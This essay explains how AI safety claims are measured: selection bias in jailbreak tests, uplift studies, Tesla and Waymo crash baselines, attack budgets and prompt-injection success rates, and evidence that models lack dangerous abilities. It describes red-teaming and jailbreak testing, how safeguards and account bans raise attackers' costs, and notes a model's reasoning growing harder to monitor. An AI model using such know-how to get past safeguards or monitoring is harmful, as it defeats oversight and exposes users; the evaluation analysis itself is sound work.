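Suppose an older model and a newer one are equally safe. Each fails on 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts, with 40 failures in common. A company builds a difficult test from the 100 prompts the older model failed. On this test the older model fails 100 times and the newer one 40 times, so the newer model appears to have cut failures by 60%. If the company had built the test from the newer model's failures, the older model would have appeared safer by the same amount.

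Testing both models on prompts the company chose because the older model handles them badly creates *selection bias*. The older model's score is too low because the company selected for its weaknesses but not for the newer model's. The bias is largest when the models have different weak spots. It shrinks if the older model's failures were partly luck, because it would get some of those prompts right on a second run.

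The fixed jailbreak prompts fit this pattern, as OpenAI acknowledges, because its attacker models wrote them to defeat earlier GPT models. This selection could explain much of the wide gap between Sol and Astra on the biology prompts, since a determined attacker can lower almost any model's score on prompts written to attack that model.

OpenAI built its main conversation tests around its existing models' weak spots, so these tests have a milder form of the problem. The factual accuracy test does too. One of its two measures is whether the tested model repeats a specific error that a user reported, which puts earlier models at a disadvantage because one of them made that error.

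There are good reasons to build tests this way. A saturated test can't show an improvement, and a company that wants to fix its model's faults has to collect examples of them. The results show whether OpenAI has fixed known problems, but they are a poor measure of how much safer the new model is on everything else.

OpenAI kept the *held-out attacker*, which wrote half of the fixed prompts, out of Astra's training. This guards against an inflated score for Astra but not a deflated score for Sol, because the attacker's prompts were also attempts to defeat past models.

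To correct the deflated score, OpenAI could have the same attackers spend equal effort writing prompts against Astra and then run those prompts on Sol. It could also let attackers start afresh on each model and adapt to its answers, as it did in its multi-turn test, where Astra also did better than earlier models. That test is better evidence of a general improvement than the fixed prompts are, although the attackers came from internal red-teaming exercises and may have learned their methods on older models.

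It isn't always clear whether a test has this bias. OpenAI built a simulated message board containing instructions to misbehave, and revised the test repeatedly until it drew out the behaviour OpenAI wanted to study. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI's description of the test doesn't say which model it used to judge whether each revision was working. If it was Sol, the test favours Astra, but if it was Astra, Astra's result is more impressive than it looks.

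### People with and without the model

Comparing a model with a human expert measures the model's knowledge, but many safety claims are about what people could do with the model's help. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, covers models that could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. Astra's high virology score makes such help more plausible, but it doesn't show that a novice with Astra could do the laboratory work. The novice would still have to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and carry out the steps by hand.

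In a *controlled uplift study*, researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups get the same task, time and internet access, but only one gets the model. Graders then score the results without knowing which group each person was in. The *uplift* is the difference between the two groups' scores. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill and motivation, so a difference larger than chance would produce is probably due to the model.

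OpenAI lists earlier uplift studies in a *wet lab* (a laboratory for hands-on biology or chemistry) among its evidence on biological risk. For Astra, it also ran four question-based tests of laboratory skill. The model passed OpenAI's indicative level on three of them, so OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, but says further wet-lab studies may change this conclusion. Giving the wet-lab studies more weight seems right, because the questions are a cheaper substitute for watching people do the work.

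Small studies can easily miss a large effect. In a hypothetical study with 30 novices in each group, suppose 6 succeed without the model and 12 succeed with it. The success rate doubles from 20% to 40%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +43 percentage points. Because this interval includes zero, a company could accurately report "no statistically significant uplift." Readers should check whether the interval's upper end is below the level of uplift that the company would consider dangerous.

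The company also has to say whether that level is relative or absolute. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the success rate, while a rise from 40% to 60% increases it by only half but adds ten times as many successes per hundred people. The result also depends on the control group's tools. If the group may use last year's chatbot as well as a search engine, the study measures only what the new model adds to those tools. Each model in a series could then add little, even if the latest one adds a great deal compared with a search engine alone.

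### Tesla's baseline

Car crash statistics are a useful example of how much a baseline can change a safety claim, because outsiders can check some of the figures against public records. Tesla sells driver-assistance software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes while a human driver watches and takes over when necessary. In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, described a car on FSD as ten times safer.

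Reuters (2026) found that Tesla had counted its own crashes only if they set off an airbag, but had taken the national rate from crashes in which a tow truck removed a vehicle. Many tow-away crashes are too mild to trigger airbags, so this made the average driver look worse. Marco Benedetti, a former government statistician at the University of Michigan, repeated the comparison using airbag crashes for both groups. In his comparison, Teslas travelled about three times as far between crashes as other cars, rather than ten times.

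Tesla says it chose the tow-away database because, of the federal databases it considered, that one comes closest in severity to its own "major collisions". About 72% of crashes in the main alternative involved only property damage. That is a fair reason to prefer the tow-away database, but according to Reuters the same federal data also show which crashes set off airbags.

Tesla has since dropped its simpler Autopilot system from the figure but kept the tow-away baseline. In 2026 the news site Electrek reported Tesla's claim as one major collision per 5.3 million miles on FSD, against one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, a factor of eight. By November Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* by the pseudonymous analyst Motorhead (2026).

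Tesla considers a comparison within its own fleet more direct, and it published the data for one to support an application for European approval. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard covers North America from January to October 2025. Cars on FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles, or one per 5.0 million miles. The table compares that rate with four baselines. The first uses the national figure that Electrek reported, and the other three use the dashboard's counts.

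| Baseline | Miles per major collision | How many times as far cars on FSD travelled |
|---|---|---|
| All US vehicles, tow-away crashes | 660,000 | 7.6 |
| Manually driven Teslas without active safety features | 850,000 | 5.9 |
| Manually driven Teslas with active safety features | 2.0 million | 2.5 |
| The same, adjusted to the roads on which drivers used FSD | 2.5 million | 2.0 |

Much of the drop from 5.9 to 2.5 comes from *active safety features*, such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring, and from other differences between older and newer cars. Age also distorts the national comparison. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for all US vehicles, according to Reuters.

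The last row corrects for road type. Drivers did 63% of their FSD miles on highways, compared with 46% of their manual miles, and highways are much safer per mile. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 0.21 major collisions per million miles on highways and 1.00 on local access roads. Multiplying the manual rate on each type of road by the miles FSD drove there and adding up the results gives about 753 major collisions, the number expected from manual drivers with FSD's mix of roads. FSD had 382, which is 49% fewer. Without the correction, the difference would be 61%.

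Halving major collisions would still be a large benefit, and FSD had the lower rate on every type of road. But we can't tell from these data how much of the difference FSD caused. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that drivers choose when to switch FSD on. If they drive manually in the hardest conditions, FSD will look safer than it is. An uplift study avoids this problem by assigning people at random. The FSD figures also describe software and an attentive human together, so they can't support a claim about the software driving alone.

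Road mix also affects trends. Motorhead reports that the non-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. At the 2025 crash rates for each type of road, that shift would raise FSD's overall crash rate by about 7% with no change in the software.

### Waymo's matched benchmarks

By June 2026, robotaxis run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle.

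Waymo bases its human baseline on police records and mileage data from the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Location strongly affects the comparison. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is 90% below the local human rate of 6.71. The same figure would be 66% below Phoenix's human rate of 1.95. Adjusting for location can therefore make a company look better or worse, and Waymo advises against using a national average.

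The definition of a crash matters even within Waymo's own data. The reduction in airbag crashes is 82%, but it is 95% if one counts only airbags that open in the Waymo car. Waymo displays both figures and puts the lower one in its summary. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably understates its advantage on those.

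The serious-injury figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that the human benchmark predicts. Even with so few crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99% if the benchmark is treated as exact. Waymo has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the crash and mileage data. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the result may not apply elsewhere.

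A poor baseline can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. In February, Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles by Tesla's robotaxis in Austin. Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles implies about 3.5 crashes over that distance, so the robotaxis crashed four times as often. Fortune also used a government-based estimate of one crash per 500,000 miles, which made the robotaxis' crash rate look more than eight times as high.

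The 500,000 figure may use the wrong unit. According to Waymo's summary of national data for 2022, there was one police-reported crash per 540,000 miles, but one crashed *vehicle* per 304,000 miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The per-vehicle rate is the right comparison for a single fleet, and by that rate the robotaxis crashed about five times as often as other cars. Even this probably overstates the difference, because robotaxi operators must report any contact that causes damage, while people often don't report minor crashes to the police. Fourteen crashes in so few miles was still a bad sign, but the "eight times" figure is unreliable.

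### When the previous model is the right comparison

When a company decides whether to release a new model, the previous one is often the right baseline. Sol was already available when OpenAI released Astra, and many users would have kept using Sol if OpenAI had held Astra back. The difference between the two models is therefore a reasonable first estimate of what the release changed. OpenAI relies on this argument in the card. It reports that Astra's chain of thought has become harder to monitor, but says it is "confident in still deploying this model to the wider public" because Astra has a better record than Sol on respecting restrictions. Waymo likewise says it compares its cars with all local drivers to measure the cars' effect on the status quo.

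The argument is strongest when the new model replaces the old one and people use it for the same work. But Astra is more capable than Sol, so people are likely to give it longer tasks and more access, and each failure may do more damage. Astra is also OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and Sol's record can't show how much harm might come from abilities Sol did not have.

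Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also let standards slip. Suppose a company accepts any model whose failure rate is no more than 10% above its predecessor's, perhaps because the company's tests can't detect smaller changes. After five releases, each with a failure rate 10% higher than the one before, the rate would be 61% higher than at the start, although every release had passed. A fixed limit on the failure rate would prevent this, and so would comparing every new model with the same earlier model.

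The company may also have better options than releasing the new model or keeping the old one as it is. Adding the confirmation policy to Sol cut its rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% without changing the model, so a company could compare a new model with an old one that has better safeguards. The transport writer David Zipper makes a similar point in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026). He argues that even if robotaxis prove safer, there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes.

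Waymo regards a fall in crashes as evidence of a benefit, but doesn't treat its crash comparison as proof that its cars are safe enough. It uses a separate safety case, prepared before release, to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable.

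## The attack budget: how hard the testers tried to break the safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with new safeguards against its use for hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Claude Mythos 5, describes a public competition to defeat nearly the same safeguards on an older model. Entrants made about 100,000 attempts. Nobody found a *universal jailbreak*, which would unlock most or all of the forbidden tasks, and only two jailbreaks worked on any task. The UK AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's own safeguards and within a few hours had a jailbreak that got the model to answer hacking questions.

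Both results can be right, because competitors had to get the model to carry out a whole task, while the institute's first jailbreak only obtained single answers. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get the model to carry out several harmful steps in a row, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. Still, a reader who saw only "100,000 attempts, no universal jailbreak" would think much better of these safeguards than one who saw only "jailbroken within hours".

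Neither reader knows the *attack budget*, which covers how many attempts the testers made, how many hours and how much money (including computing power) they spent, how skilled they were, what access they had, and how free they were to change approach after a failure. The claim that a system "resisted all attacks" means little without the budget, because it is also true of a system that nobody attacked.

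Entrants made many attempts in the competition, but their time and tools were limited. Anthropic estimates the total effort at around 1,000 hours, or about 36 seconds per attempt. Entrants had no direct programming access to the model, so they couldn't automate their attacks heavily, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists these limits itself. A private competition on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

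Skilled testers with more time per attempt got further. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, needed five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak to the launch safeguards, then used it to complete one of the harder tasks. Another firm, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours on a single task and failed.

### Success within *k* attempts

Suppose each attempt at a harmful goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. By the same reasoning as for clean test runs, *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Therefore

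chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 0.01, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts, 50% within 69, and 98% within 392. A company can therefore make the same system look almost unbreakable or almost defenceless by choosing *k*. A judge's false alarms add up over repeated attempts in the same way.

The average success rate per attempt isn't enough to work out the risk, because it doesn't show how the failures are distributed. For example, testers might try 100 harmful goals on each of two systems. On the first, every goal has a 1% chance of success per attempt. On the second, one goal always succeeds and the other 99 never do. Both systems average 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts at each goal, attackers will have achieved about 63 goals on the first system and one on the second. The second system is easier to repair, but anyone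 who wants that one goal will achieve it on the first try.

Real results fall between these extremes. Anthropic ran an automated attacker against Mythos 5 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, and 0.45% of the attempts succeeded. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the formula predicts at least one success in about 24 of the 40. The attacker succeeded in only eight, so some scenarios were more vulnerable than others.

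With additional safeguards switched on, the share of successful attempts fell slightly, to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded rose to 11. Anthropic found that this rise could have been due to chance. It published both measures, where a less open company could have published only the one that improved.

Small rates per attempt can also hide differences between models. On an older test by Gray Swan, single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time against each of three Claude models. Within 100 attempts, the success rates were 4.8% for Mythos 5, 6.1% for Mythos Preview and 9.6% for Opus 4.8. Rounding could explain the differences, since "0.1%" covers anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, which works out to between about 5% and 14% over 100 attempts.

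### 392 attempts against one

Huang and colleagues ran the jailbreak comparison that gave one method 392 tries and the other only one. They tested both methods on a version of Meta's Llama 2 and reported success rates of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for the established rival. Chouldechova and colleagues worked out from the study's description how each rate was obtained.

For their own method, Huang and colleagues generated 392 answers to each harmful prompt. A program picked the most promising answer, and the attack counted as successful if the judge found that answer harmful. For the rival method, they generated and judged one answer per prompt. A method with a 1% chance per answer would score about 98% under the first rule and 1% under the second. Huang and colleagues' method may still be better, but we can't tell from the scores of 0.89 and 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest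 giving the rival method 392 tries as well.

They also point out that the term "attack success rate" is misleading, because it usually means the share of goals that attackers reached, not the share of attacks that worked. Anthropic avoids the ambiguity in its coding test by reporting both rates.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition achieves by itself, using Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts. With one try each and no jailbreak, 31% of the prompts had worked on a smaller version of Llama 2. With 50 tries each, 83% worked. The researchers also changed one of the model's settings, so the extra tries may not account for the whole rise. But the best jailbreak in the original study, which also had about 50 tries per prompt, reached only 88%, under a different judge. Much of an elaborate attack's apparent power may therefore come from repetition.

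A second experiment showed the averaging problem in a real model. The researchers tried 100 prompts 49 times each under many different settings. The average success rate for a single try stayed near 20% under most settings. But the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose under some settings, because more prompts had a small chance of success.

Allowing more attempts tends to raise an attack's success rate, which makes researchers who invent attacks look better and companies that defend models look worse. Readers should check that two success rates are based on the same number of attempts before comparing them.

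### Two figures for GPT-6 Astra

A *prompt injection* is a malicious instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI reports two prompt injection results for Astra that seem far apart. In an internal test, Astra withstood the attack in 99.79% of queries on average, up from 96.23% for what appears to be GPT-5.6 Sol. In Gray Swan's external test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol.

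Part of the gap comes from the counting rule. The internal figure implies a 0.21% success rate per query. At that rate, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 3.1% of the time. The attacks probably explain most of the rest. Gray Swan chose 1,810 attacks from a larger pool from competitions held in early 2026, in which people tried to make leading models do things like leak data or make unauthorised payments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers an earlier version of the test, for which the selection favoured attacks that worked on several models.

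Readers can't use the formula to convert one figure into the other. For Sol, the internal rate of 3.77% per query would imply a 44% success rate within 15 attempts, but Gray Swan measured 27.0%. A likely reason is that successful attacks cluster in the more vulnerable scenarios. In Anthropic's results on the earlier version, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, that would imply 38% within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

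A business about to let an agent read its email mostly wants to know whether somebody who keeps trying will get through. The 8.5% figure comes much closer to answering that, because it covers repeated attempts with attacks that skilled people wrote. The 99.79% figure is more useful for estimating the number of successful attacks. If 10,000 hostile messages like those in OpenAI's test arrived in a month, about 21 would succeed.

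Even the 8.5% depends on the testers' choice to stop at 15 attempts, but an attacker who can send 15 emails can also send 150. If all scenarios are equally vulnerable, the formula gives a rate of 59% within 150 attempts. If the attack always works in 8.5% of scenarios and never works in the rest, the rate stays at 8.5%. OpenAI's chart helps by showing the rates for one, 10 and 15 attempts, but results for a few hundred attempts would narrow this range much more.

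Astra's 8.5% isn't directly comparable with the 2.0% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5, also within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test, because OpenAI and Anthropic used different sets of attacks. OpenAI used 1,810 for Astra, and Anthropic used 1,130 for Opus 5. Sol's rate was 27.0% on OpenAI's set and 20.0% on Anthropic's, so OpenAI's seems to be harder. If Opus 5's rate rose in the same proportion, it would be 2.7% on OpenAI's set. Opus 5 is therefore probably more resistant than Astra on this test, though its rate might not rise in proportion. In a later card, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the same benchmark.

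### Fixed and adaptive tests

In a *fixed test*, testers run the same prepared attacks on every model. In an *adaptive test*, the attacker sees how the model responds and changes approach. Fixed tests make fair comparisons easier, but a real attacker can invent attacks unlike any in the model's training.

Gray Swan's test uses a fixed set of attacks from competitions that ended in April, months before Astra's release, so the entrants could not have tailored their attacks to the finished model. An attacker who studied Astra might succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

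Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security. It cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr and colleagues examined published defences and found that adaptive attackers could defeat most of them. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an automated attacker that refines its attempts based on the responses it gets. Google makes these attacks as strong as possible because "weak attacks do little to inform us" about how vulnerable a system is.

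Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. In Gray Swan's older fixed test, single attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded 0.1% of the time. In Anthropic's adaptive test of web browsing, where professional red-teamers attacked the model without extra safeguards, 29.7% succeeded. The tests also used different settings, so adaptation can't explain the whole gap. But a reader who saw only the first number would greatly underestimate how often attacks succeeded in the browsing test.

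Attackers described as "adaptive" also differ in how much they have practised on the model being tested. The automated attacker in Anthropic's coding test had practised on the same scenarios, but against older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its 0.45% success rate against Mythos 5 therefore doesn't show what it could do after practising on Mythos 5. Against Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, even with extended reasoning switched on. Sonnet 4.6 is probably a weaker model, though, and Anthropic says its result is not directly comparable.

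Adaptive tests can exaggerate the danger too. Anthropic notes that its attackers could practise on the test scenarios and try many times, whereas real attackers usually don't know the exact system they face and risk detection with every attempt. Companies build their own adaptive attackers, which makes the results hard to compare. VentureBeat, a technology news site, gives the example of one lab's robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks and Anthropic's 31.5% success rate for adaptive attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser. These numbers can't be ranked together because they measure different things.

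### How companies state their budgets

OpenAI estimates that its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra's safeguards used 200,000 GPU-hours to run Astra. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip, so this equals about 23 years on a single chip. The figure excludes running the attacking models, so the full effort was larger. The attackers could also see Astra's chain of thought and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't. This is a substantial budget, but GPU-hours don't measure how many attempts OpenAI made or how often they succeeded. The search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with hacking, and OpenAI added protections against them.

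Four outside firms also tested Astra's safeguards and were told which stage had blocked their attempts. OpenAI reports that the firms found no jailbreak that met its criteria, but it doesn't report how long they spent testing. OpenAI first checks how much of its policies a jailbreak gets round, then how much the jailbreak weakens the model's performance, so a jailbreak that worked for only one narrow task might not qualify.

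Anthropic gives more detail about outside testers. The table shows what each company reports.

| Test | Stated effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: automated search, GPT-6 Astra | About 200,000 GPU-hours, a partial count | New jailbreaks, number not given |
| OpenAI: four outside firms, GPT-6 Astra | Hours and attempts not given | No jailbreak that met the criteria |
| Anthropic: public competition, safeguards like Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two for single tasks |
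| Anthropic: Trajectory Labs, Claude Opus 5 | About 100 hours | One task completed |
| Anthropic: 10a Labs, Claude Opus 5 | About 16 hours, plus an automated attacker | No task completed |
| Anthropic: Gray Swan's automated attacker, Claude Opus 5 | 150 attempts per task | No task completed |

Hours are easier to interpret than GPU-hours, but a total can hide how the time was divided among testers. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 described more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 outside testers. That averages about 12 hours each, much less than the 100 hours that Trajectory Labs alone spent on Opus 5. Many short efforts are good for finding a wide range of obvious weaknesses, but not for finding attacks that take a week to develop. VentureBeat also noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 did not show how success rates change over repeated attempts. The Astra card does,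 which is an improvement.

Google's public statements about prompt injection have been less specific. In May 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) called Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family and said that automated red-teaming had "significantly" raised its protection rate, leaving the details to a separate white paper. VentureBeat found that the launch materials for Gemini 3, released that November, described stronger resistance but gave no number. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers severe risks in areas such as weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, but not prompt injection. Google had published its testing methods, so the missing figure doesn't mean that it did no testing. Without a figure, though, a buyer could not use the launch claim to compare Gemini 3 with other models.

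### Layers and the attacker's costs

Companies reply that testing one layer understates the protection of the whole system. OpenAI says this about its jailbreak tests of the bare model, and Anthropic's browsing test supports it. The safeguards in use at the time cut the attack success rate against Mythos 5 from 29.7% of attempts to 6.5%, and an updated set cut it to zero across 129 scenarios. But Anthropic built the updated set in response to those results, so new attacks would be a stronger test of it.

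How much protection a second layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the first. Suppose a model produces harmful answers to 10% of attacks and a filter misses 10% of harmful answers. If the failures are independent, 1% of attacks succeed. If the filter misses exactly the harmful answers that the model produces, 10% still succeed. OpenAI trains its biology filters separately from the model to make shared failures less likely, and Anthropic uses one safeguard to check what an agent reads and another to check its next action.

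The coding results show that added layers don't always help equally. Additional safeguards cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning by 70%, from 7.03% to 2.09%, but the rate against Mythos 5 by only about 9%, from 0.45% to 0.41%. The few attacks that got past Mythos 5 may have been ones that the safeguards also tended to miss, but this explanation is tentative because only about 36 of 8,000 attempts succeeded before the safeguards were added. The layers argument is a good reason not to treat a result for the model alone as the product's failure rate, but readers need a test of the full system to know how much the layers add.

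The companies also argue that safeguards are useful even if they can be broken. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. Google (2025) says that its layers make attacks harder and more expensive. Anthropic makes a more precise claim, that it expects Fable 5's safeguards to hold for several days of continuous attack by top experts. The UK institute's results partly support this. The institute broke the safeguards for single answers within hours, but still couldn't reliably complete long tasks after roughly two more days.

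Detection can raise the cost a great deal. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of getting the attacker's account banned. The chance of succeeding before a ban is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 9%

Without bans, a patient attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually. Bans help less if banned attackers can easily come back. With ten accounts, an attacker's chance of success rises to about 62%. A company that relies on this argument should therefore report how quickly it detects attackers and how well it keeps them out.

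The effort the first attacker spent also matters less if others can copy the result. Anthropic rates a jailbreak's severity by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could obtain it. By these criteria, a jailbreak that takes experts five days and works on one task is much less serious than a universal one that anybody can paste into a chat.

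How much delay helps also depends on the harm. OpenAI worries less about a single biology answer that slips past one layer of safeguards, because it thinks someone making a weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, which gives OpenAI more chances to intervene. That reasoning is much weaker for prompt injection, where one successful attack may be enough to send a company's private data to an attacker.

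## Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Safeguards matter less if the model behind them can't do serious harm, so companies also say that some models lack dangerous abilities. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is below its Critical level in biology, at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or do the whole engineering job without human help. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted counterpart of Claude Fable 5.1, is below a level called CB-2. At that level, a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists who can develop new chemical or biological weapons.

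Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one. OpenAI tested Astra on a widely used, hardened web browser. Over a total of 41 hours, the model found previously unknown flaws and built a working attack on the official release. One such success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers chose the wrong task or gave the model too little help.

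To conclude from low scores that a model isn't dangerous, a company needs four premises:

1. The tests cover the ability.
2. The model performed as well as it can.
3. It scored below a threshold.
4. A model below that threshold poses little danger.

A weakness in any of them can greatly reduce what a low score proves. Suppose a reader gives a model a 30% chance of having some dangerous ability before seeing any results. With skilled testers, 10% of models that have the ability would score below the threshold, and so would 90% of models that lack it. After a low score, the chance that the model has the ability is

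(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 5%

If the testers are careless, perhaps 60% of the models that have the ability would score below the threshold. A model with the same low score would then have a 22% chance of being dangerous.

### What company reports left out in 2025

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published on their models' dangerous abilities. He argues in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that the models' results often looked strong, and that the companies usually didn't explain why those results indicated safety.

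OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which implied that they couldn't yet. But its model o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and scored so high on the fourth that OpenAI called it nearly saturated. OpenAI did not explain why these scores didn't show that o3 could meaningfully help novices, or what scores would have shown it.

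Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores for comparison. It mentioned open-ended red-teaming but gave no results. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds for concern about biological weapons, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests the decision depended on. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. This comparison is weak evidence, because Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, and a somewhat weaker model might be dangerous too.

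AI Lab Watch's review was less critical of Google DeepMind's hacking results, which it considered low enough to suggest that the model really lacked the ability. Even for these results, the company had not published its thresholds.

These findings concern explanations missing from the documents of that time, and they don't show that any of the models was dangerous. Companies also have a reason to keep some of their reasoning private. OpenAI, for example, shares its detailed scenarios for biological attacks only with selected outside experts, because they could help an attacker. This risk doesn't explain the lack of human comparisons, which OpenAI has since become more open about. The Astra card gives a threshold, and the expert performance behind it, for each of the four tests OpenAI uses for the High level in biology.

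### Whether the tests cover the ability

A company has to guess what stops people from making a weapon before it can design a test. For its High level, OpenAI assumes that a main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and unwritten knowledge, and its four tests cover these. For its Critical level, it considers original ideas and the design of new pathogens. In the four tests at that level, models predict the results of laboratory experiments, such as how small changes to a human protein affect its function. Prediction is part of design work, but these tests give little evidence about whether a model can come up with a new idea.

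The claim also covers more than the tests do. OpenAI's category is "biological and chemical", but OpenAI uses biology tests to classify a model for the whole category because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. A reader worried about chemical weapons learns little from these tests.

OpenAI defends these tasks as proxies. A more direct test would have the model design a dangerous pathogen, and somebody would have to build it to see whether the design worked. A proxy is a sensible alternative if it tests a skill that any dangerous model would need. OpenAI claims only that low performance on the protein test "may indicate" limited Critical abilities, and that wording seems about right.

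### Getting the best out of the model

AI Lab Watch gives three examples of how much elicitation can change a score.

| Test | Lower score | Higher score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | Anthropic ran the first test and METR, an independent evaluator, the second |
| Google DeepMind's AI research test | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | The model had several attempts instead of one |
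| One set of Meta's hacking tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers let the model reason step by step and use tools |

On the same research tasks, Anthropic scored the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24, less than half METR's score for the older model. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, and says the company should have explained the difference either way.

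The right choice between Google DeepMind's two scores depends on the claim. Someone who can check several attempts and keep the best will get results closer to 0.72, while someone who leaves the model to work unattended will get closer to 0.15. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in one of ten tries, reasoning that a developer could probably raise a 10% success rate substantially with little effort.

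Meta's case is the clearest failure of the argument. According to AI Lab Watch, Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, but the tests could not have shown this. Stein-Perlman says he picked these examples because they were bad, so we can't use them to estimate the size of a typical gap.

Refusals can also make a model look less able than it is. OpenAI asked Astra 60 questions about unwritten laboratory knowledge, with a threshold of 80%. Astra answered 63.33% correctly but refused many of the others. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, the score rose to 90.00%. Counting refusals this way raised the number of High-level tests on which Astra exceeded the threshold from two of four to three.

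Counting all refusals as successes overstates what the model knows, as OpenAI acknowledges by calling the result an upper bound. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of the count. On OpenAI's 60 questions that method gives

63.33 / (63.33 + 10.00) = 86%

where 10.00 is the percentage of wrong answers. The score is above the threshold by either method.

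Another solution is to test a *helpful-only* version, which the developer has trained to refuse much less. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this for some tests, but Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks. Anthropic suspects that some of the model's scientific weaknesses were worse in that version, and says this modestly reduces its confidence in its conclusions.

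The hacking tests of Astra show how much results can depend on time and equipment. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the lab's seven hardest challenges. In the browser test, OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents and work for more than a day. The targets differed, so the two results don't conflict. But Irregular's tests alone would have given OpenAI a much weaker case for rating Astra Critical.

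OpenAI describes its scores as "a lower bound on potential capabilities" because better prompting, further training or longer runs might raise them. This is a fair description, but it means that a model scoring below the threshold for a dangerous ability may still be capable of exceeding it. The claim that the model lacks the ability holds only if the gap between its score and the threshold is larger than anything these changes could add.

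### Choosing the threshold

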